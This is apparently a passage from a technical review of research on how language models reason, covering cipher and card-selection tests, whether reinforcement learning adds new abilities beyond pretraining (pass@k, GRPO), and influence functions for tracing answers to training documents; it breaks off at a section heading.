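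Lampinen and colleagues wrote realistic and arbitrary rules of this kind and required a choice of exactly two cards, so a random guess would be right one time in six. People did better on the realistic rules, as did Chinchilla, the larger PaLM 2 model and GPT-3.5. The advantage fell just short of statistical significance in the other two models. Overall, people did not score significantly above chance, even though a second group of 360 was offered a bonus for a correct answer. Only the slowest 15%, who took more than 80 seconds, beat chance, and only on the realistic rules. The larger models generally did better than people.

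People and models also made different mistakes. People tended to choose the two cards that the rule mentions, D and 3 in the example. The models did this less often, but they more often picked a card to which the rule doesn't apply, such as F, together with one of the number cards. The scoring method may explain some of this difference. When Lampinen and colleagues used raw probabilities, without comparing them with a neutral context, the models' mistakes were in some cases closer to people's. People also clicked on the cards one at a time, while the models had to give both cards in a single sentence. Still, on the task with the most possible wrong answers, people and models responded similarly to familiar content but made different errors, which counts against the idea that they use the same process.

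### Shift ciphers

A test designed around human mistakes can also miss mistakes that only models make. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) therefore started from the training objective, next-token prediction, which is also called autoregression. They reasoned that if prediction shapes everything a model does, the model should do better on tasks that are common in its training text than on equally difficult rare ones. It should also do better when the correct answer is a likely piece of text, even if the task has a single right answer that doesn't depend on likelihood.

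The main example is the shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet, starting again at A after Z. With a shift of 13, "stay" becomes "fgnl", and with a shift of 12, it becomes "efmk". Decoding "fgnl" means counting back 13 places from each letter, so F becomes S, G becomes T, N becomes A and L becomes Y. Decoding "efmk" uses the same procedure, with one less place to count for each letter. But the shift of 13, known as rot-13, is more than 100 times as common on the internet as the shift of 12, because people in online forums use it to hide spoilers and puzzle hints.

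In the 2023 tests, GPT-4 decoded 51% of ordinary sentences correctly with a shift of 13 and less than 3% with a shift of 12. The prompt stated the shift and gave an example. With a shift of 12, for instance, it decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet". GPT-3.5 scored 21% with a shift of 13 and zero with every other shift.

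With a shift of 13, a mistake about direction does no harm, because 13 is half of 26 and shifting forwards or backwards gives the same letter. This could make 13 easier than other shifts, but it doesn't explain the differences among the others. GPT-4 scored 82% with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3, which Julius Caesar made famous, but only 2% with a shift of 2.

McCoy and colleagues also compared pairs of sorting tasks, using counts from C4, a large collection of web text. Their results for GPT-4 include a useful control:

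| Task pair | How much more common the first is in C4 | GPT-4 accuracy on the first | GPT-4 accuracy on the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort words alphabetically or in reverse | About 150 times | 80% | 32% |
| Sort numbers in descending or ascending order | About 1.5 times | 80% | 82% |

There is no similar gap between ascending and descending numerical order, which are about equally common in text. This suggests that reversing an order isn't hard in itself.

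The later version of the study, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (2024), tested five models. Four did noticeably better with a shift of 13 than with neighbouring shifts, while Gemini 1.0 failed at every shift. Claude 3 also decoded some rare shifts well, so it probably had a more general method than the others. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so these results don't show what current models can do.

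The probability of the answer mattered as well. GPT-4's accuracy with a shift of 13 fell from 51% for ordinary sentences to 13% for sentences with unlikely words in a scrambled order. McCoy and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule:

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

The first term on the right measures how well a candidate message fits the coded text, and the second measures how likely the message is as ordinary language. A perfect decoder gives every wrong message a fit of zero, so the second term has no effect. If the decoder is unsure, the second term can determine which message it picks. In one test, the correct message said that some people's names were "chanted for security reasons", but GPT-4 wrote "changed". Suppose a model's decoding favours "chanted" by 3 to 1, but ordinary usage favours "changed" by 50 to 1. Multiplying the two terms makes "changed" the better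 guess by about 17 to 1. McCoy and colleagues claim only that this calculation describes the problem models have to solve, not that models carry it out.

All five models had been through post-training, so these results are not a direct test of prediction alone. McCoy and colleagues attribute the pattern to next-token prediction because it makes up most of the training and because they had used it to predict the pattern beforehand. They acknowledge that other objectives could produce the same effect, since any system that learns statistically should do better on tasks it has encountered more often. Results from a base model would strengthen the case, but the smaller open models they tried scored zero on most of the tasks.

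There were also no human participants, so we can't be certain that the errors differ from people's. People also do better on practised tasks and find probable sentences easier to read. McCoy and colleagues suspect that people are less sensitive to these factors because they can apply an explicit procedure to any shift. This is plausible, since someone who can decode a shift of 13 by counting could probably decode a shift of 12, and a person who miscounts would usually get a wrong letter rather than a different fluent sentence.

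The training text explains more here than it does for Othello-GPT, because counts from the web correctly predicted which of two equally complex tasks a model would fail. But C4 is only a stand-in for OpenAI's unpublished training data, and GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3 than with 13, although 13 is by far the most common of the three in C4. The counts also don't show how a model decodes a message when it succeeds.

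### The same ciphers with written steps

Most of these tests required an immediate answer, which arguably puts a model at a disadvantage to a person with pencil and paper. McCoy and colleagues found that step-by-step prompts raised GPT-4's accuracy on the ciphers, but it still did better on common shifts and likely messages. In *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024) tested GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3.1 on all 25 shifts, with a worked example in the prompt. Writing out the steps helped considerably, but the models were still far from perfect.

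OpenAI's o1 was a stronger test because it had been trained by reinforcement learning to solve problems with a chain of thought. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) gave the preview version of o1 some of the same tasks. It did much better than the earlier models on the rare tasks. It decoded shifts of 12 and 13 about equally well when the messages were likely, but again did better with 13 when they were less likely. Its accuracy on the cipher ranged from 47% for the least likely messages to 92% for the most likely.

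OpenAI hid o1's chain of thought but disclosed how many tokens it contained. The model used far more tokens for the rare cipher than for the common one, even where its accuracy was nearly the same. It also used far more to form acronyms from the second letters of words than from the first letters, although it scored 99.9% and 100% on the two tasks. The frequency of a task can therefore affect how many tokens the model uses even when it barely affects accuracy. McCoy and colleagues suggest that this bias may enter as the model generates each step, or as it chooses between lines of reasoning, but they could not check this without seeing the steps.

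### Letter-string analogies

A dispute about analogies also involves a change from familiar to unfamiliar material. If "a b c d" becomes "a b c e", what should "i j k l" become? The usual answer is "i j k m", because the last letter moves forward by one. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022) gave GPT-3 and 57 students problems of this kind, some much harder, and GPT-3 did better overall. OpenAI had fine-tuned this version of GPT-3 to follow instructions, so the result does not isolate the effect of next-token prediction.

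Critics suspected that GPT-3 relied on familiar sequences. *Response* (2023) shuffled the alphabet and argued that a general ability should carry over to the new order. Suppose the alphabet begins q, h, d, m, s, v, k, t. If "q h d m" becomes "q h d s", then "m s v k" should become "m s v t". Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used reordered alphabets and alphabets of symbols. They first checked whether the models could name the letter before or after a given one, since a model that fails this check may not have understood the new alphabet. GPT models did worse than people on the altered problems.

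In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024), Webb and colleagues replied that the altered problems require counting through an unfamiliar order, which language models do badly for reasons unrelated to analogy. When they let GPT-4 run computer code to count positions, its accuracy did not differ significantly from people's. They also pointed out that these problems were very unlikely to be in its training data.

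The reply shows that GPT-4 could often identify the right rule, which is an important part of analogy. It doesn't show that the model could apply the rule as people do, because a program did the part the model had been getting wrong. McCoy and colleagues also expect code to do well on tasks like theirs, but they take the apparent need for it as a sign of what next-token prediction handles badly. The dispute is partly about whether keeping one's place in a new alphabet is part of analogical reasoning or a separate skill. The letter-by-letter check doesn't settle this, since a model can name the next letter and still miscount over a longer stretch.

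### Comparing effort

Other studies measure how much work a problem takes for models and for people. When a model writes a long chain of thought, researchers can easily compare its number of tokens with the time people need. *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* found that the length of a model's chain predicted human reaction times in four areas of reasoning. Chain length predicted both which problems within a task took people longer and which tasks took longer overall. The neuroscientist Evelina Fedorenko led the research, according to a November 2025 MIT News report.

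Such a correlation could arise simply because long questions take people longer to read and also lead to longer chains. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) tests this possibility for abduction, or inference to the most plausible explanation. Question length had a correlation of 0.67 with human response time and accounted for about 45% of its variation. After the researchers removed the effect of length, the link between human time and reasoning tokens was still highly significant for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI.

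*Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) found a similar match for decisions about moderating online content, but it warns that a correlation does not show that the underlying algorithms are related. A person with a pencil and a program that multiplies by repeated addition both take longer to multiply larger numbers, although their methods have little in common.

These studies all test models trained to reason at length, usually by reinforcement learning, so they do not show what prediction alone produces. The closest evidence from base models comes from the work on syllogisms. Lampinen and colleagues found that, across the five models, the models were more confident in their answers to problems that people solved faster, for the syllogisms and the simple comparisons but not for the Wason cards.

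The choice of problems also affects how closely the models' effort appears to match people's. Most of these comparisons use problems that vary in difficulty for people, and a harder problem often needs more steps by any method. On the ciphers, however, o1 used far more tokens for a shift of 12 than for a shift of 13, though there is no obvious reason why a person should need much longer to count back 12 places than 13. Comparisons that leave out such pairs will tend to make the models' effort look more human than it is.

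## What reinforcement learning adds to a pretrained model

If RL creates the ability to reason, the success of today's models is poor evidence that next-token prediction alone can produce reasoning. If RL only makes a model use an ability it already has, that ability comes mostly from pretraining.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero, released in 2025 by the Chinese company DeepSeek, seemed to support the first view. It was trained by applying RL directly to a base model, without first fine-tuning on worked examples. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) recounts that the model did remarkably well on AIME 2024, a hard American mathematics competition. Its answers grew longer during training, although they were hard to read and mixed languages. But the same method worked poorly on a smaller base model with 32 billion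 parameters, so the choice of base model clearly mattered.

R1-Zero and most of the open models in this debate use group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each problem, the model writes a group of answers, and a checker scores each one 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The training program subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides by the standard deviation. It then makes answers with positive results more likely and those with negative results less likely. If 2 of 8 answers are right, the average is 0.25, so each right answer gets about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight are wrong, their scores are identical and the model learns nothing from that problem. Reinforcement learning can therefore reinforce only what the model writes, which is a good reason to suspect that it selects reasoning rather than creating it.

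### Pass@k

To test this suspicion, researchers give the base model many attempts at each problem. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* sampled answers is correct. Researchers usually estimate it by sampling *n* answers, with *n* at least as large as *k*, and counting the number *c* that are correct:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* answers from *n*, so the fraction is the chance that all *k* chosen answers are wrong. If 5 of 100 answers are correct, pass@1 (the model's ordinary accuracy) is 5%, pass@10 is about 42%, and pass@50 is about 97%. A benchmark's pass@k score is the average over its problems. At *k* = 1 it measures how reliable a model is, while at large *k* it comes closer to measuring how many problems the model can solve at all.

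### Base models that catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after RL in this way. For mathematics, they tested Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and LLaMA-3.1-8B on six benchmarks, ranging from school word problems to AIME 2024, with up to 1,024 samples per problem. The RL-trained models did better at small *k*, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them as *k* grew. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9% ahead of its RL-trained version at *k* = 128. On AIME 2024, one RL-trained model started nearly 30% ahead of its base model but fell behind at larger *k*.

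They also ran RL themselves on the 7-billion-parameter model, using 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level questions. The table gives the model's scores on other Omni-MATH problems and on MATH500, an easier set.

| Training | Omni-MATH, pass@1 | Omni-MATH, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 steps of RL | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
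| 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

Pass@1 more than doubled on both sets, while pass@256 on Omni-MATH fell by about five points. But all six RL algorithms that Yue and colleagues tried finished slightly above the base model on MATH500 at *k* = 256, and three matched or slightly exceeded it on the Omni-MATH test problems. These results better support the claim that RL added little at large *k* than the claim that it always lowers performance there.

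Results on individual problems were similar. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 questions at least once, and its RL-trained version solved 19, all of which the base model also solved. In a sample of coding problems, the RL-trained model solved 20, only one of which its starting model had missed. Yue and colleagues also found that the base model gave high probability to the RL-trained model's answers, though they checked this on only two problems.

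Yue and colleagues also tested distillation, in which a model learns from solutions written by a stronger model. A Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the successor to R1-Zero, had a higher pass@k than its base model at every *k*. Distillation uses the ordinary next-token loss, so in this comparison next-token prediction extended the range of problems the model could solve and RL did not. However, the solutions it learned from came from a model trained with RL.

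These were small RL runs. Many of the models came from a public project, SimpleRL-Zoo, and *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (Akgül, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the RL run for its 7-billion-parameter model cost about $600. Yue and colleagues left open whether much more RL would take a model beyond what its base model can do.

### Lucky guesses and rare successes

A correct final answer does not prove that the model reasoned correctly. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that made 1,024 random guesses at a question would have about a 64% chance of getting it right at least once. A language model can do better by guessing plausible numbers.

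To check for this problem, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest questions. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the base model had answered 25 such questions correctly at least once, and it gave at least one sound solution to 24 of them. On AIME 2024, after they removed questions that seemed easy to guess, it did so for 5 out of 6, with a seventh too unclear to judge. The RL-trained model did about as well, with 23 out of 25 on GSM8K and 4 out of 6 on AIME 2024.

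One of the solutions they print as correct shows how difficult this judgment is. The problem asks how many residents of a town own all four of certain items. After several false starts, the base model found a valid equation but made two addition errors, writing 1,924 instead of 2,024 and 805 instead of 905. The errors cancelled out, so the model still reached the right answer, 73.

Wen and colleagues made the test stricter by counting an attempt only if both the answer and the reasoning were correct. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by RL. Another language model checked the reasoning several times, and the researchers read some of the hardest cases themselves. On AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, the RL-trained model now stayed ahead at every *k* up to 1,024. The 2025 result is particularly useful because that competition took place after the base model's training data ended. But the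 two models differed little on two easier benchmarks, and RL brought no improvement on Minerva.

They also explain how checking only final answers can improve a model's reasoning. Suppose sound reasoning leads to the right answer 90% of the time and flawed reasoning 10% of the time, and that 20% of a model's attempts are sound. If right answers score 1 and wrong answers 0, the average score is 0.26. Sound attempts score on average 0.64 above this and flawed ones 0.16 below it, so GRPO makes sound reasoning more common even though the reasoning itself is never checked. This argument requires only that sound reasoning succeed more often than flawed reasoning. It does not explain where the first sound attempt comes from, so it is compatible with selection among kinds of reasoning the model already produces. After 180 training steps, the model got most of the easier training questions right,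 but a substantial share of those answers still rested on flawed reasoning.

Coding is a harder test because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of unit tests by chance. Yue and colleagues found that the starting models caught up on coding too, although these models had already been fine-tuned. Wen and colleagues cite a contrary result: *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) reports that an RL-trained model kept its lead on recent coding problems as *k* grew to 1,024.

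A rare success is also of little practical use. If a model solves a problem once in 500 attempts, its user needs a way to recognize the one good answer. A programmer can do this with unit tests, but someone asking for medical advice can't. Yue and colleagues say they use pass@k to find the limits of a model's ability, not to measure its usefulness. Raising a success rate from 0.2% to 50% may create no new ability in their sense, but it lets people rely on the model for some purposes when they couldn't before.

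### Longer runs and combined skills

Some researchers think that RL needs to run longer, or on problems that pretraining covered less well. Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) ran RL for an unusually long time in *ProRL*. According to *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), their model improved most clearly where the base model was weak, on two-dimensional puzzles made of letters. Wen and colleagues report that the ProRL team saw new patterns of reasoning but acknowledged some loss in pass@k. *RL Grokking Recipe* used families of artificial problems that call for unfamiliar strategies, and after several stages of RL its model solved one family completely.

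Another possibility is that RL teaches a model to combine skills it already has. Suppose a model can double each letter of a word and can reverse a word. It may still fail to do both in sequence, which would turn "cat" into "ccaatt" and then "ttaacc". Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, argue from controlled experiments that RL can teach such combinations.

Later work partly supports this. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) used the Countdown task, in which a model must combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. After RL, models handled more numbers than they had seen in training and produced expressions with new structures. They learned balanced expressions such as (8 − 2) × (3 + 4) before deep, lopsided ones, and remained weak on those that lean to the right, such as 10 − (6 ÷ (5 − 3)).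 This weakness resembles the failure on the path-star task, because the model must write "10 −" before working out what to subtract.

In *Composition-RL* (2026), models trained with RL on problems that each combined two others did much better on problems that combined three than models trained on the separate problems. A 4-billion-parameter model scored 69% after training on the combined problems and 40% after training on the separate ones. A 30-billion-parameter model scored 78% and 58%.

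Practicing skills separately often doesn't teach a model to combine them. *OMEGA* (2025) used RL to train models on pairs of mathematical skills, without any problem that needed both. The models often scored above 69% on each skill but failed to combine them in almost all cases. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) also found that practice on combined tasks improved the single skills more reliably than practice on single skills improved the combined tasks.

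Even RL on combined problems may not help a model that has never been trained on any combinations. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models had to solve a chain of small algebra problems, each using the previous result. RL on chains of three to five parts brought large gains if fine-tuning had included some two-part chains, but no gain if it had included none, although the model could solve each part alone. *Select and Improve* notes that this conflicts with the result of Yuan and colleagues. A likely reason for the lack of gain is that a model that never completes a chain never receives a reward, but how often a model completes one by chance will depend on the task and the model.

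### Experiments with known pretraining data

The full training data for Qwen2.5's base models isn't public, so it is hard to tell whether a skill that appears after reinforcement learning is new. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, by Charlie Zhang, Graham Neubig and Xiang Yue, avoids this difficulty by using artificial word problems. A program generates a network of quantities that depend on one another and turns it into a story about, say, animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. The number of arithmetic operations sets the difficulty. Because every correct step is known, Zhang and colleagues could require correct reasoning as well as a correct answer, which rules out lucky guesses.

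They trained models with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of problems with 2 to 10 operations, then applied RL on problems from different difficulty ranges.

- On problems with 2 to 10 operations, RL raised pass@1 but not pass@128, whichever problems it used. This is the pattern that Yue and colleagues reported.
- On problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could sometimes solve, RL on problems of that length raised pass@128 too.
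- The same RL also helped on problems with 15 to 20 operations, where the base model had almost never succeeded. The largest gain in pass@128 was 42%.

RL therefore extended the models' abilities when the training problems were just beyond what they could do reliably. The models had nothing new to learn from problems that were too easy, and they solved too few of the hardest ones for RL to have correct answers to reward. These gains still depended on pretraining. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues varied how often the base model had seen a second type of story, always in its simplest form, with two operations. RL did not carry the model's skill over to the new stories when these examples made up none or 0.1% of the pretraining data, but it did when they made up 1%, even for problems with 20 operations.

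Mid-training, which here means next-token training on suitable problems before RL, also helped. With the same amount of computation, models given mid-training and then RL did 10.8% better on the hardest problems than models given RL alone. Some of the improvement people credit to RL may therefore come from additional next-token training on well-chosen text.

The experiment shows that RL can extend a procedure a model has already learned, but not that it can produce a new one. The models were trained only on arithmetic stories, and every "new" problem was either a longer chain of familiar operations or a familiar calculation in another setting.

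Chess allows a similar test with data that people produced. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (July 2026) pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters to predict the moves of human games from the website Lichess. They then fine-tuned models to write out possible continuations before choosing a move, and applied RL to chess puzzles, rewarding a model only if every move of its solution was right. They ran RL on models of four sizes, starting from different points in pretraining.

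Pretraining loss predicted puzzle accuracy after RL very well. The rank correlation was −0.93 after a little RL and −0.99 after a lot, so a model that predicted human moves better almost always ended up solving more puzzles. Models that had seen more games also improved faster. Shen and colleagues summarize both effects in one equation:

accuracy after RL = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C₀)

L is the pretraining loss, N the number of parameters, T the number of pretraining tokens and C the computation spent on RL. C₀ is a fixed reference value of C. The first term is the accuracy when C equals C₀, and g is the gain in accuracy from each tenfold increase in C. The equation holds only before accuracy levels off. A language model with 1 billion parameters, trained mostly on mathematical text, showed the same pattern.

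Pass@16 hardly changed during RL in the larger chess models, and more pretraining often raised it further than more RL, which suggests that RL was selecting among moves the models could already produce. Its effects on individual moves were more mixed. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes raised a correct move from below 5% probability into the model's top three, and sometimes made a wrong move that the model already preferred even more likely. These gains and losses partly offset each other, which helps explain why pass@16 hardly changed.

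A model's accuracy just before RL can be a poor guide to its accuracy afterward. Tang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Next-Chunk Reasoning RL Really Better than SFT?*, prepared the same base model for RL in five ways. The version fine-tuned on a mixture of long chains of thought and brief solutions from a mathematics website had the lowest average accuracy before RL, 27.5%, and the highest after it, 61.1%. Tang and colleagues conclude that mixing the two styles of solution had confused the format of the model's answers, which RL then repaired. Some of what RL adds is therefore the habit of answering in a usable format.

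In *Diversity or Precision?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) show that the ordinary next-token loss is equivalent to a form of RL with episodes one token long. The correct token gets a reward of 1/p, where p is the probability the model gave it, and every other token gets zero. They then changed this reward during pretraining to concentrate more probability on the correct token. The models with more concentrated predictions did better after RL, even though more varied predictions might be expected to give RL more to explore.

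### Selection among likely tokens

In a May 2026 study, Akgül and colleagues had base models answer mathematics problems and recorded, at each position, which token the RL-trained version would have chosen. The two models' choices differed at only about 1% to 4% of positions. The RL-trained model's choice was nearly always among the base model's five most likely tokens, and on average it was about the second. Akgül and colleagues write that it never fell outside the top five, but their table shows that it did at 0.01% to 0.12% of positions. The differences clustered where the base model's next-token prediction was uncertain.

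Akgül and colleagues then replaced the base model's token with the RL-trained model's choice wherever the two disagreed, and accuracy rose to exactly that of the RL-trained model. This was bound to happen, because both models always chose their most likely token, so correcting every disagreement reproduces the RL-trained model's answer. Two other results are more informative: random replacements did not help, and replacing tokens only where the base model was uncertain, without checking for disagreement, recovered much of the gain, and all of it for one pair of models. They also trained a small add-on, with less than 0.5% as many parameters as the base model, to imitate the RL-trained model on 100 problems. With it, the base model matched the RL-trained model's accuracy on MATH500 and GSM8K.

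On this basis, Akgül and colleagues built a cheap training method, ReasonMaxxer. It takes 20 answers to each of 50 problems that the base model sometimes gets right, and trains only at the uncertain positions, favouring tokens from correct answers and discouraging those from wrong ones. With Qwen2.5-7B, it scored 70.6% on MATH500 for about $5 of computation. Two models trained by full RL scored 65.6% and 73.2%, at estimated costs of $600 and $6,300. ReasonMaxxer still rewards a model's own answers when a checker finds them correct, although Akgül and colleagues call it RL-free. Unlike full RL, it does not repeatedly sample new answers as the model changes.

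Other methods leave the model's weights unchanged. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) draw answers from a base model after raising the probability of each complete answer to a power. If one answer is twice as likely as another, a power of 4 makes it 16 times as likely. They report results close to those of RL on several benchmarks without a reward or further training, though each answer takes much more computation. If RL did only this, it would sharpen the model's probabilities equally everywhere. Shen and colleagues tested this idea on their chess models and found that it fits only moderately well, since RL sharpened the probabilities in some positions far more than in others.

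Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, add random noise to a pretrained model's weights many times, keep the versions that do best on a task and combine their answers by vote. This rivals standard RL methods for large models, but in small models useful variants are too rare to find this way. The result suggests that pretraining leaves a large model's weights very close to those of many specialized models. However, the method needs problems with known answers to select the good variants, and voting by itself improves accuracy.

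In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) adjusted a base model's activations to bring out particular reasoning steps, such as going back to check a result, and used a model trained to reason to determine when each step was needed. This closed much of the performance gap between the two models without changing any weights. The result is good evidence that the base model can carry out the steps, but their timing came from the trained model, and knowing when to doubt a result is arguably a large part of reasoning well.

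### When each side is right

The two sides partly disagree about what counts as new. Suppose an answer has 1,000 tokens and RL changes ten of them, each to a token that the base model would have chosen with a probability of 0.3. Each new token was already a likely choice, but the base model would make all ten choices together only about once in 170,000 attempts, so in practice no one would see the full solution. Real problems usually have several routes to the answer, which makes success more likely, and Yue and colleagues found that a few hundred attempts are often enough on standard mathematics benchmarks.

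The case that RL mainly selects among solutions the base model can already produce is therefore strongest for short RL runs and for familiar kinds of problems that the base model sometimes solves. Most public experiments on mathematics are of this kind. RL does more when the model has the necessary skills but rarely completes the whole chain of steps, and when the training problems are hard enough to require new combinations of skills but easy enough that some attempts earn a reward. The controlled experiments suggest that RL has almost nothing to reinforce when the model lacks the necessary skills.

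In all these cases, RL depends on what the model has already learned from next-token training. This favours the view that prediction provides most of the material for reasoning, but only if "next-token prediction alone" is read loosely, because the base models in the best-known comparisons may have learned from worked solutions that other models wrote. The chess models come closer to the strict reading because they began with human games alone. But before RL, Shen and colleagues had to teach them to write out their reasoning, using continuations that a pretrained model had generated.

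## Tracing simple mathematics back to training documents

If much of a model's reasoning ability comes from next-token training, we should be able to ask which documents it comes from. In the Othello and chess studies, the researchers generated or chose all the training data for a single purpose. A commercial language model learns from trillions of tokens on all kinds of subjects, so nobody can read them all to find the source of one answer.

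Researchers can instead estimate each document's contribution with an influence function, a formula that statisticians developed in the 1970s to measure how much a single observation changes a result. Koh and Liang (2017) adapted it to deep learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) used it in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* to rank 5 million pretraining documents by their effect on language models' answers to simple mathematical questions.

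### The formula and a small example

Influence functions estimate how a model's output would differ if its developers had left one document out of the training data. Retraining the model without that document would show the exact difference, but repeating this for every document is impractical for a large model.

The influence function replaces the new training run with a calculation on the existing model. Suppose we can adjust how much one document, z, counts in training. The model's weights θ are then the ones that minimize

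(1/n) Σ L(zᵢ, θ) + ε L(z, θ)

Here L is the loss on a document, n is the number of documents, and ε is the extra weight given to z. Setting ε to 0 gives the original model, and setting it to −1/n cancels z's share of the average, which removes it. The influence function measures how fast the weights start to change as ε moves away from 0. It then assumes that they keep changing at that rate until z is gone. The result is

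estimated change in f after removing z = (1/n) ∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

- ∇L(z, θ) is the gradient of the loss on z. It gives the direction and strength of the document's pull on the weights.
- H is the Hessian, a matrix that describes how sharply the average loss curves in every direction. Where the curvature is high, the other documents hold the weights firmly in place, and the same pull moves them less. Multiplying by the inverse, H⁻¹, accounts for this.
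- f is whatever the researchers want to explain, such as the loss on a particular answer or the activity of one attention head. Its gradient, ∇f(θ), shows how much f changes when the weights move.

If f is the loss on an answer, a positive result means removing z would make the answer less likely, so z supports it.

For example, suppose the training data are 1, 2, 3 and 6, and the model has a single weight θ, which is its prediction for every number. If the loss on a number x is (x − θ)²/2, the best prediction is the mean, 3. The gradient of the loss on x is θ − x, which is −3 for the number 6. The Hessian is 1, and because f is just θ, its gradient is also 1. The formula therefore estimates that removing 6 changes the mean by ¼ × (−3) = −0.75. The actual change is −1, because the mean of 1, 2 and 3 is 2.

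| Number removed | Gradient | Estimated change in the mean | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | +0.50 | +0.67 |
| 2 | 1 | +0.25 | +0.33 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | −3 | −0.75 | −1.00 |

The estimates are a quarter too small because the formula uses the curvature of the loss on all four numbers, even though one has been removed. With n numbers the shortfall is 1/n, so this particular error hardly matters for a large data set. The formula also ranks the four numbers correctly, and researchers mostly use influence functions to rank documents.

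Neural networks cause more serious problems. The formula assumes that training has reached a true minimum of the loss, but developers usually stop earlier, and a network's loss can curve downwards in some directions. Researchers usually adjust the Hessian so that it has a usable inverse. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, point out that this also moves the result away from the effect of leaving a document out. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, therefore read an influence score as the trained model's response to giving a sentence more weight, not as a direct prediction of what retraining would produce.

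### Making the calculation affordable

For a model with 7 billion parameters, the Hessian has about 49 quintillion entries, which makes it far too large to store or invert. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse et al., 2023) used an approximation called EK-FAC on models with up to about 50 billion parameters. EK-FAC treats the layers as independent, so each layer has its own block of the Hessian. It replaces each block with a product of two much smaller matrices, one describing the layer's inputs and the other the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, which has a million weights, the block has a trillion entries and the two smaller matrices have 2 million in total.

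Later papers emphasize different results from this work. Ruis and colleagues cite the finding that larger models rely on documents more abstractly related to the text they produce, while Sindlinger and colleagues cite the observation that influence mostly reflects a text's surface features rather than its meaning. These results lead to different expectations about reasoning, but both could be true, since a larger model might depend less on exact wording and still depend on it a good deal.

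Even with EK-FAC, ranking all the pretraining documents for a single question takes about as much computation as pretraining. Ruis and colleagues therefore drew six documents from each batch that the models had seen in training, for a total of 5 million documents of 512 tokens each, or about 2.5 billion tokens. They could not use many more than 80 questions because they scored the documents for every question in one pass, which required keeping all the questions' gradients in memory at once.

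### Factual and mathematical questions

The two models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, belong to Cohere's Command R series and were trained on the same pretraining data. Ruis and colleagues gave each model 40 factual questions and 40 reasoning questions. For the smaller model, half of the reasoning questions were two-step calculations such as (7 − 4) × 7, and the other half asked for the slope of a line through two points. The larger model received the same slope questions, along with linear equations such as 5x + 21 = 91. Each model could solve at least 80% of the problems of each type it received.

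The factual questions, such as the name and height of the world's tallest mountain, serve as a comparison because a model can answer them only from memory. If a model also answers mathematical questions from memory, a few documents containing the solution should strongly influence each answer, and those documents should differ from question to question. If it applies a general method, the same documents should each contribute a little to the answers to many questions of one type.

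Ruis and colleagues calculated each document's influence on the whole response, including the written steps, and divided each score by the response's total loss in nats to compare long and short responses. The scores therefore measure how a document affects the likelihood of a response, whether or not the response is correct. In one example, the smaller model had to find the slope of the line through (93, 28) and (74, 47). It correctly divided 19 by −19, then wrote that it would multiply the ratio by −1 "to reverse the direction of the line". That would have given 1, but the model wrote the correct answer, −1. A document could get a high score for making this confused step more likely.

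### What the influential documents had in common

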